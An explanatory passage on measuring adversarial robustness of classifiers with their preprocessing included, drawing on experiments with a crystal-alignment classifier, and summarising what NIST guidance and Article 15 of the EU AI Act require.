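The figures for ΔA and ΔE are useful only if they describe the whole system, including its ordinary preprocessing. The crystal-alignment classifier, for example, receives a window of readings from two radiation monitors. For each monitor, the software subtracts the window's average and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start until the window is 630 readings long.

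Suppose a window contains only the readings 10, 12 and 14, which normalise to about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attacker adds 5 to every reading, the normalised values stay the same. An attacker who works directly on the normalised values could add 0.3 to each, but no real readings could produce the result, because normalised values always average zero. Changing the readings also cannot alter the zeros that the software adds after normalisation.

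Standard attack software works on the model's input and can produce impossible signals like these. Fink and colleagues therefore included the normalisation and padding in what the software attacked, so that it had to search for changes to the original readings. They also tried leaving out each step. The table shows their results with one software package.

| Test | Robust accuracy reported by the software | After checking attacks on the deployed system |
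| --- | --- | --- |
| Full preprocessing | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Normalisation not updated during the attack | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding ignored | 71.6% | 91.9% |

With both packages, leaving out a step created a gap of 9 to 23 points between the two measurements. The software made the classifier look weaker than it was because many of its attacks were impossible or failed on the real system. In the most extreme case, an attack that ignored both steps as well as the expected noise pattern gave a robust accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 79.4% for the proper test with the same package.

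Discarding the invalid attacks doesn't solve the problem. In the last column, the incomplete tests give 86.8% and 91.9%, both above the full test's 83.8%. The software had tried changes that could not work instead of some that could, so the classifier now looked stronger than it was.

Testing an image model without its preprocessing can hide a weakness entirely. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz more than doubled their attack's success rate after 10,000 queries by exploiting an unsafe scaler. A test that started from the already resized image would have missed this advantage.

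Measured robust accuracy depends even on the choice of software. With full preprocessing and the same attack settings, the crystal classifier's robust accuracy was 79.4% in one package and 83.8% in the other. This 4.4-point difference is almost as large as the five-point benefit in the second illustrative calculation. When a benefit is that small, a designer should use more than one attack and take the lowest robust accuracy.

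### What do NIST and the EU require?

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum level of robustness. They write that it may be impossible to maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness together, and that most cases have no mathematically best trade-off. They recommend measuring these qualities at the same time and comparing defences on a Pareto plot. They also want developers to try to break their own defences. An organisation has to decide which qualities matter most for its use. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the application.

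The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes legal duties but sets no numerical thresholds. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in its instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples that suit the circumstances and the risks.

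According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products such as machinery and medical devices.

The article doesn't define "appropriate" or specify a test for robustness, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could use the decision rule to explain why a defence suits the risks, but the article doesn't guarantee that a regulator would accept the calculation.

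The duties apply to the system, not just the model, so the declared accuracy should presumably be measured with any preprocessing defence in place. If a provider adds a filter after release and clean accuracy falls by three points, the accuracy stated in the instructions would no longer be correct.
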